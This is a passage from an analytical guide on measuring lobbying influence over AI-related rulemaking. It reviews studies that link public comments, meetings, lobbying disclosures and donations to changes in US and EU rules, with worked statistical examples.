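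The EU AI Act went through a longer series of drafts and amendments. The Commission published its proposal in 2021, members of the European Parliament tabled thousands of amendments, and the final Act followed in 2024. An auditor can compare position papers with the amendments and then check which amendments reached the Act. A member who copies a company's paragraph into an amendment has listened to the company, but the wording has no legal force if the amendment fails.

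Both comparisons should include groups that wanted stricter rules. Someone who searches only companies' papers will find only companies' phrases, even if campaigners supplied just as many.

### Matching comments to single provisions

A rule may contain hundreds of provisions, and a participant who cares about one of them gains nothing if the agency changes another. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that the whole document is therefore the wrong unit for measuring change. The alternative is to follow each provision separately:

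1. Extract every provision from the draft and final rules, recording who must, may or must not do what. "Developers must report malfunctions within 3 days" is one provision.
2. Pair each draft provision with its counterpart in the final rule. A draft provision without a counterpart has been dropped, and a final provision without one is new.
3. Decide whether the agency left each paired provision alone, reworded it or changed what it requires.
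4. Split the comments into separate requests and link each to the provision it concerns.
5. Compare what happened to the provision with what the commenter asked for.

Pairing provisions across versions of a text is difficult because agencies renumber sections, split sentences and move requirements into tables. If the software doesn't match a provision to its new form, it will record the old form as dropped and the new form as an addition.

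### What the older studies found

In an early attempt to measure influence in rulemaking, Marissa Golden (1998) examined comments on eleven rules at three agencies and found little sign that business had an advantage. Yackee lists her study among works arguing that comment periods seldom lead to major changes.

Later studies with larger samples reached a different conclusion. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. The effect of business also grew as its share of the comments rose. A regression that expresses this pattern has roughly the following form:

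change in rule = a + b × (what business wants) + c × (what others want) + d × (business share of comments × what business wants)

The change in the rule and what commenters want are both scored from −1 for less regulation to +1 for more. The observed pattern means b and d are positive and c is close to zero. If b is 0.2, d is 0.5 and business wants less regulation (−1), its comments shift the rule by −0.4 when business sends 40 per cent of all comments and by −0.6 when it sends 80 per cent.

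A positive d could arise because agencies have little reason to resist a request nobody opposes. It could also arise because business comments heavily on rules where the agency has made costly mistakes, which the agency then corrects. Only the first explanation suggests that other groups lost something by not commenting.

Susan Webb Yackee had people code almost 1,500 comments on 40 rules from four agencies, along with the draft and final texts. Her 2019 review reports that rules tended to move in the direction commenters wanted, and that their specific recommendations often appeared in the final text. Agencies were less responsive when Congress had given them clear instructions. This may matter for AI, where agencies often apply old, general statutes that leave them more discretion to act on comments.

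An auditor can also test the influence of coalitions, not just single commenters. Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied US Department of Transportation rules and found that groups lobbying together could shift policy, particularly when they agreed on what they wanted. The wider project behind their study covered 36 rules and almost 500 comments. Each rule began with an advance notice inviting views before the agency wrote a draft, so the researchers could see early comments that an ordinary docket would lack. They found that early commenters helped set the agenda and sometimes stopped unwanted rules. An auditor who starts from the proposed rule would miss both effects.

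Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) summarises a larger study by Maraam Dwidar of jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisation, but not from business-dominated or bipartisan coalitions. Larger and richer coalitions did better, as did those lobbying on rules that attracted little attention. These findings are compatible with Yackee and Yackee's, since a company may do well alone or in a mixed coalition and still gain nothing from signing a letter with 20 other companies.

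The type of request matters too. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, by the regulation scholar Stuart Shapiro, examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them. Two groups could therefore have the same 42 per cent success rate even if one mostly won clearer wording and the other mostly won lighter duties.

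### When an agency cites a comment

Coding the text of rules is slow, so some researchers instead count how often an agency cites a comment when it explains its decision. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, used this measure to study comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to higher-quality comments, but it did not respond more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members.

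Citations are easy to count, but agencies also cite comments they reject, because they have a legal duty to answer significant ones. A well-funded company that might sue will often get a careful written refusal.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to that text. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

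An auditor who counted every citation as a success would overstate responsiveness about threefold on average. The error would also favour the groups that agencies are most careful to answer, so the results could show an industry advantage where none existed. Love's measure may miss some smaller successes, though, such as when an agency leaves the binding text unchanged but states in its explanation that the rule doesn't cover a company's product.

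Citations and changes to the text can still go together. *Comments that Count* (2026) used language models and citation tracking to study companies' letters on the SEC's corporate governance rules. Most letters from public companies sided with management, and the companies that sent them tended to have weaker governance. The SEC was more likely to cite public companies' letters in final rules, and the letters were more likely to precede material changes in line with their requests, especially when they sided with management. The study supports Yackee and Yackee's finding, but it covers only one agency and a subject in which managers have an unusually direct interest.

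### How DOCKET follows comments into rules

Spangher and colleagues applied provision matching to far more rules than people could code by hand. They used language models to extract 301,892 provisions from the proposed rules in DOCKET, 374,026 from the final rules and 13.6 million separate claims from the comments.

There are trillions of possible pairs of claims and provisions, so the researchers used three filters. The first converts each text into an embedding and retrieves the claims closest to each provision. A second, slower model reads each retrieved claim together with the provision and scores how well they match. For every pair scoring above 0.20, a language model, GPT-5-mini, then decides whether they match. The same process links agencies' published responses to the comments they answer.

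Spangher and colleagues checked several parts of this process:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| First filter alone | F1 of 0.49 |
| Second filter, on 2,982 pairs it had not seen | F1 of 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini's decisions, compared with a stronger model's | 92.9% agreement |
| Known links between comments and responses in the net neutrality docket | Found 88% |
| 50 labels from each of eleven steps, checked by people | 95% accurate |

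F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is 1 if both are perfect. The last step can remove false matches but can't restore true ones that an earlier filter discarded.

The second filter's errors are a particular concern for AI policy because it scored below 0.1 at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical AI, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates self-driving cars. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at agencies such as the aviation and workplace safety regulators. The test data for each low-scoring agency contained only 1 to 25 true matches, so those scores are uncertain. Even so, an auditor of AI rules at these agencies should check a sample of matches by hand before using the data.

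Small errors at each step also add up. If a finding depends on four steps that are each 95 per cent accurate, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81 per cent of the time.

### How often agencies adopted commenters' words

To measure responsiveness, the researchers took 1,000 matched pairs of a comment and a provision. The agency had modified the provision in 800 pairs and added it to the final rule in the other 200. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the agency had adopted the commenter's wording.

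| | Wording taken up directly | Request met in the agency's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on modified provisions | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Comments on added provisions | 26% | 32% |

Allowing only for sample size, the true figures in the first column could plausibly be 9 to 13 per cent for modified provisions and 20 to 32 per cent for added ones. People checked 51 cases that the model had labelled as direct uptake and confirmed 80 per cent of them. The labels did at least fit the agencies' own replies. By those labels, agencies had taken up the wording of 74 per cent of the comments they said they agreed with and 2.6 per cent of those they disagreed with.

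The second column shows how often agencies met a request in their own words, which a plagiarism check would miss. On both kinds of provision, they did this slightly more often than they copied the submitted wording.

These percentages don't describe comments in general, because the sample excluded provisions the agency left unchanged. In the 6,954 dockets with both a proposed and a final rule, agencies kept 80,246 provisions unchanged and modified 12,466. For example, 100 comments might ask for changes, 80 to provisions the agency leaves alone and 20 to provisions it modifies. If the agency adopts the wording of 10.8 per cent of those 20, about two of the 100 commenters will find their words in the rule.

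Another weakness of the figure for added provisions is that the model received only the comment and the final rule, whereas for modified provisions it also received the proposal. If the software wrongly classed a provision from the proposal as added, a commenter who quoted the proposal would seem to have written the final text.

DOCKET records 70,279 provisions as dropped and 71,857 as added. Some of these changes are certainly real, but the software may often lose track of a reworded provision and count it as both dropped and added, which would also produce two large and nearly equal totals.

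Studies give very different figures for how many proposed provisions survive. By DOCKET's counts, 57 per cent reappear in the final rule. Leahey found that only a third survive, while in Fan and Yao's study of EPA rules, agencies dropped fewer than 2 per cent. Fan and Yao note that Leahey's method, which matches sentence structure, can't recognise a requirement that an agency has rewritten without changing its function. Their own software pairs any two provisions that are moderately similar, so it has probably paired some deleted provisions with neighbours that use the same vocabulary. Before drawing conclusions about who got provisions removed or added, an auditor should check by hand a sample of those the software classifies as dropped or new.

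### Comments and changes at the EPA

Fan and Yao chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring those that had attracted a lot of attention. Their software extracted 12,243 provisions from the proposed versions of 29 of them and none from the other seven. It then linked 70,075 comments to the provisions they discussed.

The software linked comments to only 684 provisions (5.6 per cent), and 168 attracted five or more commenters. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of those 168, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest.

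The gap of 17.5 percentage points looks like responsiveness, but it might come from differences between rules. Here is an invented case with two rules, in which comments have no effect at all:

| | Much-discussed provisions | Revised | Other provisions | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (controversial) | 80 | 64 (80%) | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| Rule B (routine) | 20 | 8 (40%) | 380 | 152 (40%) |
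| **Both together** | **100** | **72 (72%)** | **500** | **248 (50%)** |

Within each rule, the agency revises much-discussed provisions no more often than others. Combining the two rules still produces a 22-point gap in revision rates, because most of the much-discussed provisions are in the rule the agency was rewriting anyway.

Fan and Yao therefore compared provisions within the same rulemaking and expressed the result as an odds ratio. The odds of revision are the probability that a provision is revised divided by the probability that it isn't. For all rules together, the odds are 69.0/31.0, or 2.23, for much-discussed provisions and 51.5/48.5, or 1.06, for the others. The odds ratio is 2.23/1.06, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

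Within the same rulemaking, the odds ratio was 1.54, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. If the EPA revises 51.5 per cent of ordinary provisions, this ratio implies that it revises about 62 per cent of much-discussed ones in the same rule, but the interval is compatible with anything from 47 to 75 per cent. The data can't distinguish a substantial effect from none, so they don't show that comments made no difference.

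Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that comments drive most changes. The EPA revised about 6,300 provisions, and the software linked comments to at most 684 of them, leaving at least 89 per cent with no matching comment. The software may have missed some links, and Fan and Yao did not measure how many. General objections to a rule can also lead an agency to change provisions that no letter mentions.

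Fan and Yao also asked whether opposition mattered. The EPA revised 62.3 per cent of provisions with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. Fan and Yao conclude that the EPA was not simply counting supporters and opponents. The test is weaker than it sounds because some provisions had both, and because it counts revisions in any direction. If opponents wanted a pollution limit loosened and the EPA tightened it, the provision would still count as revised. A proper test of responsiveness would compare the direction of each change with the direction commenters wanted.

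### Editing or real change

An agency can revise a provision without changing what anyone has to do. For each of the 116 much-discussed provisions that the EPA had revised, Fan and Yao checked whether the revision was editorial or substantive. They compared the results with who had commented, counting a provision as "organisational" if their software classed most of its commenters as organisations.

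Their software first sorted the revisions by text similarity. The two authors then read the provisions without seeing its labels, and corrected them.

| | Mostly organisations | Not mostly organisations | Share organisational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software's labels** | | | |
| Editorial | 43 | 15 | 74% |
| Substantive | 28 | 30 | 48% |
| **Corrected by people** | | | |
| Editorial | 13 | 2 | 87% |
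| Substantive | 57 | 43 | 57% |

The corrected table has 115 provisions because the readers decided that one had not changed. In a two-by-two table, the odds ratio is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other:

- Software's labels: (43 × 30) ÷ (15 × 28) = 1,290 ÷ 420 = 3.07
- Corrected labels: (13 × 43) ÷ (2 × 57) = 559 ÷ 114 = 4.90

On either set of labels, provisions discussed mainly by organisations were more likely than others to receive only an editorial change. The correction raised the odds ratio from 3.07 to 4.90 but also widened the approximate confidence interval from 1.41–6.71 to 1.05–22.9, so the higher ratio doesn't mean the evidence is stronger. The corrected ratio depends heavily on the two provisions in the smallest cell. If one of the 13 had been in that cell instead, the ratio would be (12 × 43) ÷ (3 × 57), or 3.02.

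The pattern is also weaker within single rulemakings, where the ratio was 1.42 (interval 0.51 to 4.00), and it depends on the looser of the two rules for identifying organisations.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that organisations lost. Shapiro found that agencies grant requests for clarification more often than requests for substantive change. If an organisation asked the EPA to define a term and the EPA did so, the change would count as editorial even though the organisation got everything it wanted. Fan and Yao themselves think that organisations and individuals tend to comment on different kinds of rules, and that the inequality lies in who can find and contest the provisions that matter.

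### Why text similarity failed

The software classified 58 of the revisions as editorial, but the readers agreed that only 15 were. It measured the similarity between embeddings of the draft and final provision, with 1 meaning the same, and used fixed cut-offs to label the result. A score of 0.95 or more meant unchanged, 0.85 to 0.95 edited, 0.55 to 0.85 substantively modified, and anything lower dropped.

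These cut-offs measure how closely the new text resembles the old one, whereas the readers asked whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. Changing "within 3 days" to "within 15 days" greatly changes the company's duty, but the similarity stays high because only one number is different. Turning a long sentence into a numbered list can lower the similarity without changing anyone's duties. The deadlines, thresholds and exceptions that companies lobby hardest over are often just a few characters long, so the method is most likely to miss the changes that an audit of influence is meant to find.

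Fan and Yao tested whether software could distinguish substantive changes to provisions from editorial ones. Its agreement with the readers was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.137. The software found only about half of the substantive changes, and at least four-fifths of the provisions it labelled editorial were substantive. The two readers had a kappa of 0.816 with each other, but they also wrote the study and may share assumptions that outside readers would not.

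Another setting had a larger effect on the totals. When the software required a provision to stay in the same numbered section, 61.8 per cent of provisions counted as substantively modified. Without that requirement, the figure was 27.4 per cent. The lower figure is more plausible because the EPA often renumbers sections. A researcher who published only the higher one could have concluded that the agency substantively changes most of the provisions it proposes.

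For an AI rule, a language model could replace the similarity score. It would compare both versions of the provision, answer the question the readers used (whether a regulated company would comply differently), and have to quote the words that make the difference. People should still code a sample blind. Extracting numbers, dates and exceptions separately and comparing them directly also helps, since a computer can detect a change from 3 to 15 without interpreting the text.

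### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies mostly measured different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong.

| Study | Unit | Rules | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Whole rule | Over 30 federal rules, 1994–2001 | Change in the rule's content | Business influences rules, others don't |
| Love | Citation of a comment | 854 federal rules, 2017–2023 | Change in binding text | About two-thirds of citations come with no change |
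| Spangher and colleagues | Comment paired with a changed provision | 44 agencies, 2016–2026 | Commenter's wording adopted | 10.8% on modified provisions, 26% on added ones |
| Fan and Yao | Provision | 29 EPA rulemakings, 2010–2022 | Any revision | More revision across rules, no clear link within them |

Results from the same docket can differ depending on the unit of analysis and the outcome measure. Suppose a rule on hiring software has 50 provisions, and a vendor asks for changes to eight of them. The agency cites the vendor's letter on six, makes two of the changes and uses the vendor's wording for one of them. It also revises 15 provisions that the vendor didn't mention. All 17 revisions make the rule slightly looser, as the vendor wanted.

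| Measure | Result for the vendor |
|---|---|
| Did the whole rule move its way? | Yes |
| Requests the agency cited | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Requests the agency granted | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Requests granted in the vendor's wording | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Provisions revised: those it contested, compared with the others | 25%, compared with 36% |

The vendor won by the first measure, but by the last measure the agency was less likely to revise a provision if the vendor had complained about it. Both results are accurate, even though they suggest opposite conclusions about the vendor's influence.

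Agencies also differ. Wagner and co-authors (2021) studied deliberation over rules in several programmes, including those of the Federal Communications Commission, and concluded that it influences rules, but found substantial variation. The SEC regulates companies that can afford detailed letters on every proposal, while many of the comments the EPA receives come from campaigns. Timing may matter even within one agency. Fan and Yao's link between comments and revisions was concentrated in rules proposed between 2010 and 2015, and weakest for rules finalised under President Trump. Those comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason not to assume that a success rate measured under one administration holds under the next.

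None of the four studies in the first table is specifically about AI, so an auditor can't assume that their rates apply to it. Many of the AI dockets that Tran and colleagues collected led to no regulation, which leaves no provisions to pair. For a request for information that ends in a plan, the auditor can use preference attainment, with the government's earlier orders and speeches in place of the draft. Where an agency publishes both the draft and final versions of an AI rule, auditors can read every provision by hand, since one rule may contain a few hundred. Two coders could record what each commenter asked for, what the agency changed and in which direction, and use the software only to look for anything they missed.

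## Adding private meetings and lobbying to the public record

Comparing a draft rule with the final one misses whatever officials settled before the draft. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) gives an example from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. Its staff could have written general standards and let the card networks set the fees, but they proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction. Several of the Fed's governors questioned the idea of a cap at the meeting that approved the proposal, which drew about 11,000 comments, congressional hearings and a bill to repeal it. The final rule kept a cap but raised it to about 21 cents.

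An auditor comparing the two texts would find that the cap rose from 12 to 21 cents, in the banks' favor, but would miss the larger decision to have a cap at all. The staff made that decision while they were still meeting companies such as Visa. Both figures also came from that period, as the median and the 80th percentile of the costs reported by 131 banks, which the staff surveyed in autumn 2010, before proposing anything.

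A docket can also leave out the best-connected participants, since a company that likes the draft has little reason to comment on it.

US agencies don't usually have to disclose whom they met before proposing a rule. Financial regulators did so voluntarily after the 2008 crisis, which is why much of the research concerns banks. *Don’t “Screw Joe The Plummer”* studies the origins of the Volcker rule, which limits banks' speculative trading. It combines five agencies' meeting logs with about 8,000 letters, all from before the agencies proposed the rule. Financial institutions put far more effort into influencing the rule than anyone else did.

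### Meetings and share prices at the Federal Reserve

To test whether meetings benefited companies, Libgober collected 904 logs of Fed meetings and 7,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules, then looked at share prices in the three hours after the Fed announced each rule. If investors thought a rule favoured a company, its shares should have risen. Libgober compared each company that had lobbied with its most similar competitor that hadn't, matching them on size, political spending, number of lawyers in senior posts and coverage by stock analysts. Libgober measured price changes in standard deviations so that volatile shares wouldn't count for more than steady ones.

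Shares in companies that had met Fed officials before a proposal gained about 0.5 standard deviations within half an hour of its announcement, while shares in their closest competitors gained 0.25 to 0.33. The gap was worth $1.5 billion to $5 billion to the companies that had met officials. After final rules, companies that had commented did no better than their closest competitors.

Libgober's explanation is that meetings reach the staff who write a rule while they still have choices to make. Comments arrive later, and junior lawyers often summarise them for the people in charge. But companies choose whether to ask for a meeting, and those with the most to gain may be the most likely to ask. Matching companies on size and spending can't fully remove that difference.

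The comparison can also understate the effect of comments. If a bank's letter wins a later starting date for every bank, its competitor's shares rise too and the gap between them is zero. Libgober read the first three requests in 215 letters from listed companies and found that about three-quarters of the letters won at least a partial concession. In the hour after the final rule, shares in companies that won something rose 0.13 standard deviations on average, while shares in those that won nothing fell 0.15. The letters may well have worked, but more for whole industries than for single companies.

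### Lobbying the White House review office

Outside groups can also lobby OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, which has had to log these meetings since 1993. Haeder and Yackee used the logs to study 1,526 final rules reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied on only 126 of them (8 per cent), and may have picked the rules they expected to change. The researchers therefore modelled which rules attract lobbying before estimating how much the text of lobbied rules changed. The last column below gives 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

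| One more… | Additional share of the text changed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Interest group of any kind | 0.6 points | 0.04 to 1.1 |
| Meeting with industry groups only | 2.3 points | 0.5 to 4.0 |
| Meeting with public interest groups only | 5.0 points | −1.4 to 11.4 |

Haeder and Yackee conclude that lobbying by industry alone is associated with more change and that lobbying by public interest groups alone is not. The table supports only the claim about industry. The estimate for public interest groups is larger than the one for industry, but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or twice that of industry. There were probably too few such meetings to tell.

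The measure also counts changes to the text but not their direction, and the researchers describe the result as an association that may not be causal. Their examples tell us more about direction. In one, drug companies lobbied on a Food and Drug Administration rule, and one group asked for a delay affecting a common asthma drug. No public interest group lobbied, and the published rule allowed another year.

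The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65 per cent of the people at OIRA's meetings with outside groups represented regulated industries and 12 per cent represented public interest groups. The Center favours stronger regulation, but anyone can repeat the count from the public meeting logs. OIRA meets any group that asks, so the 65 per cent reflects who requested meetings, just as a share of a docket reflects who submitted comments.

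### Donations to groups that then comment

Companies can also pay for someone else's comment. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments that companies and non-profits made between 2003 and 2016 with the grants listed in the tax filings of large companies' charitable foundations.

In an average year, 0.175 per cent of possible pairs of a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule. A donation from the company to the non-profit in the same year or the year before raised that chance by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 per cent. The researchers compared each pair with itself in other years, so a bank's long-standing sympathy with a housing charity, for example, can't explain the increase. In the strictest version of the test, donations made the year after a comment showed no such link, which makes it less likely that companies were rewarding non-profits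 for comments already sent.

The comments also became more alike after a donation, but only by about 0.06 standard deviations, and the evidence for this was weak. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was 0.16 standard deviations closer to the company's own comment. In these cases, agencies that regularly name commenters mentioned the company about a third more often. These outcomes measure attention, and Love found that most citations come without a change to the binding text, which is a reason not to read the outcomes as concessions.

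In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poorer families' access to credit. The next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule, saying it would shut out borrowers who couldn't afford a large down payment. Bertrand and colleagues don't allege any deception. The institute may already have held that view, and the money may have helped it take part. But officials who didn't know about the grant would have seen what looked like independent agreement between a bank and a consumer group.

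The companies gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, equal to 47 per cent of their estimated spending on lobbying the same agencies. An auditor could run this test on AI dockets, and the think tank grants that OpenAI announced in August 2026 would be a natural case. Foundation filings do not include gifts that a company makes directly.

### What US disclosures show about AI

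US lobbyists must report their clients, their fees, the subjects they worked on and the government bodies they contacted, but not what they asked for. To find AI lobbying, an auditor has to search the subject descriptions for keywords, and the totals depend heavily on the keywords chosen.

Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, counted 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists as AI lobbyists in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2022. The 2025 group worked for more than 1,000 clients. Many lobbyists had several clients, so there were 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs, 82 per cent of them on behalf of companies or their trade groups.

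Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a reprint of an analysis by the money-in-politics research group OpenSecrets, counts only 774 organisations in the same year. Public Citizen used wider search terms, but 90 per cent of the lobbyists it counted had mentioned AI itself, so the terms probably explain only part of the gap. Two of the figures are also easy to confuse, because Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 lobbyists and OpenSecrets more than 3,500 reports.

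Spending figures are even harder to compare. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) by Bloomberg Government, which sells policy information to lobbyists and others. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported Bloomberg Government's figure for the first quarter of 2026 as more than $53 million, up 36 per cent on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record reported for the last quarter of that year. Bloomberg Government must have changed its data or method between the two reports, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

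Keyword searches also miss AI lobbying that filings describe in other terms. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* notes that one firm's filing for the chipmaker Nvidia describes issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Sales of AI chips to China were a major subject of dispute at the time. An auditor can catch such cases by compiling a list of AI companies and reading all their filings.

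AI developers' own lobbying spending is still rising. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, lobbying mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that its total for the half-year exceeded that for all of 2025. These amounts don't show whether a company wants more or fewer rules. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing in its comment on the AI Action Plan, so adding its spending to that of companies that want fewer rules would give a misleading total.

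Lobbyists also move to wherever the next decision will be made. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, after more than a year of concentrating on the White House, they turned to Congress, which had to decide what to do with the administration's new AI framework. An audit that covered only Congress or only the White House would show a rise or fall in lobbying when lobbyists had just moved from one to the other.

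### Campaign money

Companies and their investors also spend on elections. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars, including lobbying money, are going into the fight over AI rules. Meta's $45 million for a group that fights state AI bills is one of the larger known contributions. Federal political committees report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor may be a non-profit that does not disclose its own funders.

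Campaign money is hard to connect to a particular text, since it usually supports a candidate who will vote on many things. An auditor can at least record which committee members benefited from it before the committee's AI hearings. There is some evidence that donors also do better outside Congress. Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more during White House review when the groups lobbying on them included leading donors to congressional campaigns.

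### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

EU records cover lobbying meetings better than American ones do. Organisations that lobby declare their budgets in a Transparency Register, commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with them, and members of the European Parliament have had to do the same since 2023. The lists give dates, names and a short subject, which is often enough to tell whether a meeting took place before or after a draft.

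Most analysis of these records comes from campaigners. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025. That total covers all technology rules, so it doesn't show how much they spent on the AI Act. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on internal documents and data to argue that technology companies had privileged access to senior policymakers in the final talks on the Act. It says they used that access to resist rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

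The dispute continued over the code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it from September 2024, and some 1,000 participants gave feedback. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies still had more access than others and had weakened the rules. In an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar complaint about a few American companies near the end of the drafting.

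Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Small organisations could therefore have had the same formal access as Google but been unable to use it.

An auditor can test the claim that companies weakened the code by comparing its published drafts. Meta wrote a confidential paper attacking the second draft as "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The auditor would list the provisions Meta objected to and check whether the next draft softened them. A softer provision would show responsiveness, but not necessarily to Meta, because the US government and other companies had also objected to the code. Meta refused to sign the finished version in July 2025, so it evidently did not get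 everything it wanted.

Lists of meetings don't cover other parts of the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports campaigners' complaints that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies dominate the private bodies that write the Act's technical standards. An auditor would need those bodies' membership lists as well as the Commission's records.

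The EU's later simplification proposals show why the dates matter. In July 2025, the heads of large European companies asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, and in November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Comparing that proposal with the law as finally amended would miss the main concession, because the proposal already included it. The comparison has to start from the original Act, and the relevant meetings are those before November. A search of the meeting lists alone would miss the open letter.

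### Linking a register to a docket

The work consists mostly of matching names and dates:

1. Give each organisation one name, as in the docket, with subsidiaries under their parent and hired lawyers under their client.
2. Mark the dates on which the agency published the proposal, closed the comment period, sent the final draft for White House review and published the rule.
3. Match each contact to a docket by subject and date. Logs seldom give a docket number. The log of a Fed meeting with Visa mentions only "interchange fee provisions", which someone has to recognise as the debit card rule. Libgober matched 770 of the 904 logs to at least one rule. Label each match as certain or probable.
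4. Merge the lists, keeping every organisation that appears in any of them.
5. Count the contacts by stakeholder type at each stage.

Here is an invented result for the rule on software that reads medical scans:

| Organisation | Comments | Meetings before the proposal | Meetings after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Small seller | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sellers' association | 1 | 2 | 1 |
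| Hospital association | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients' group | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Industry had six of the seven meetings (86 per cent) before the proposal, although the docket looks balanced, with two of its four comments from industry. The organisation with the most meetings does not appear in the docket. This is only evidence of access. To go further, the auditor would compare the proposal with what the large seller wanted, perhaps using slides attached to the meeting logs.

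It is safer to leave lobbying payments out of such a table and record only that an organisation reported contacting an agency in a given quarter. A lobbying report gives one total for all the subjects and bodies it lists, so Bertrand and colleagues had to divide each total evenly among those listed. That rule assigns the Food and Drug Administration $100,000 of a $300,000 report that also names the House and the Senate, even if the lobbyist made only one phone call to the agency.

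### What stays out of sight

Even good logs say little about content. The Fed's list everyone who attended a meeting but are vague about what the visitors said.

Much contact with lawmakers is never logged. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) reports that nearly 50 people spoke at congressional hearings and briefings on AI from May to early August 2023, while hundreds of meetings took place behind the scenes. Members of Congress don't have to publish such meetings. OpenAI's Sam Altman also had a private dinner with lawmakers. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, thought the dinner helped explain his friendly reception at a hearing. The guest lists of the closed Senate forums are known only because senators' offices and guests disclosed them.

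Some people who influence policy for a living don't have to register as lobbyists. US law generally exempts anyone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. Other work falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. Public Citizen gives the example of a former chairman of the federal energy regulator whose consulting firm represents data centre companies in talks on the rules of a regional electricity market. Those talks affect how AI companies get power, but they don't appear in lobbying disclosures.

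Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff, and some countries have no register. To fill these gaps, an auditor can request officials' diaries and emails under any freedom of information law, or ask participants directly. The dataset should say "no recorded contact" for an organisation that appears in none of the sources, because "no contact" would be a guess. Otherwise a government that publishes every meeting will look more heavily lobbied than one that publishes nothing.

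## Telling influence and capture from mere agreement

Even a complete list of comments, meetings and payments shows only who tried to shape a rule. To learn whether they succeeded, an auditor must estimate what the rule would have been without their involvement. Capture is harder to establish because the auditor must also show that the change went against the public interest and that the industry intended it.

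### Why a match is weak evidence

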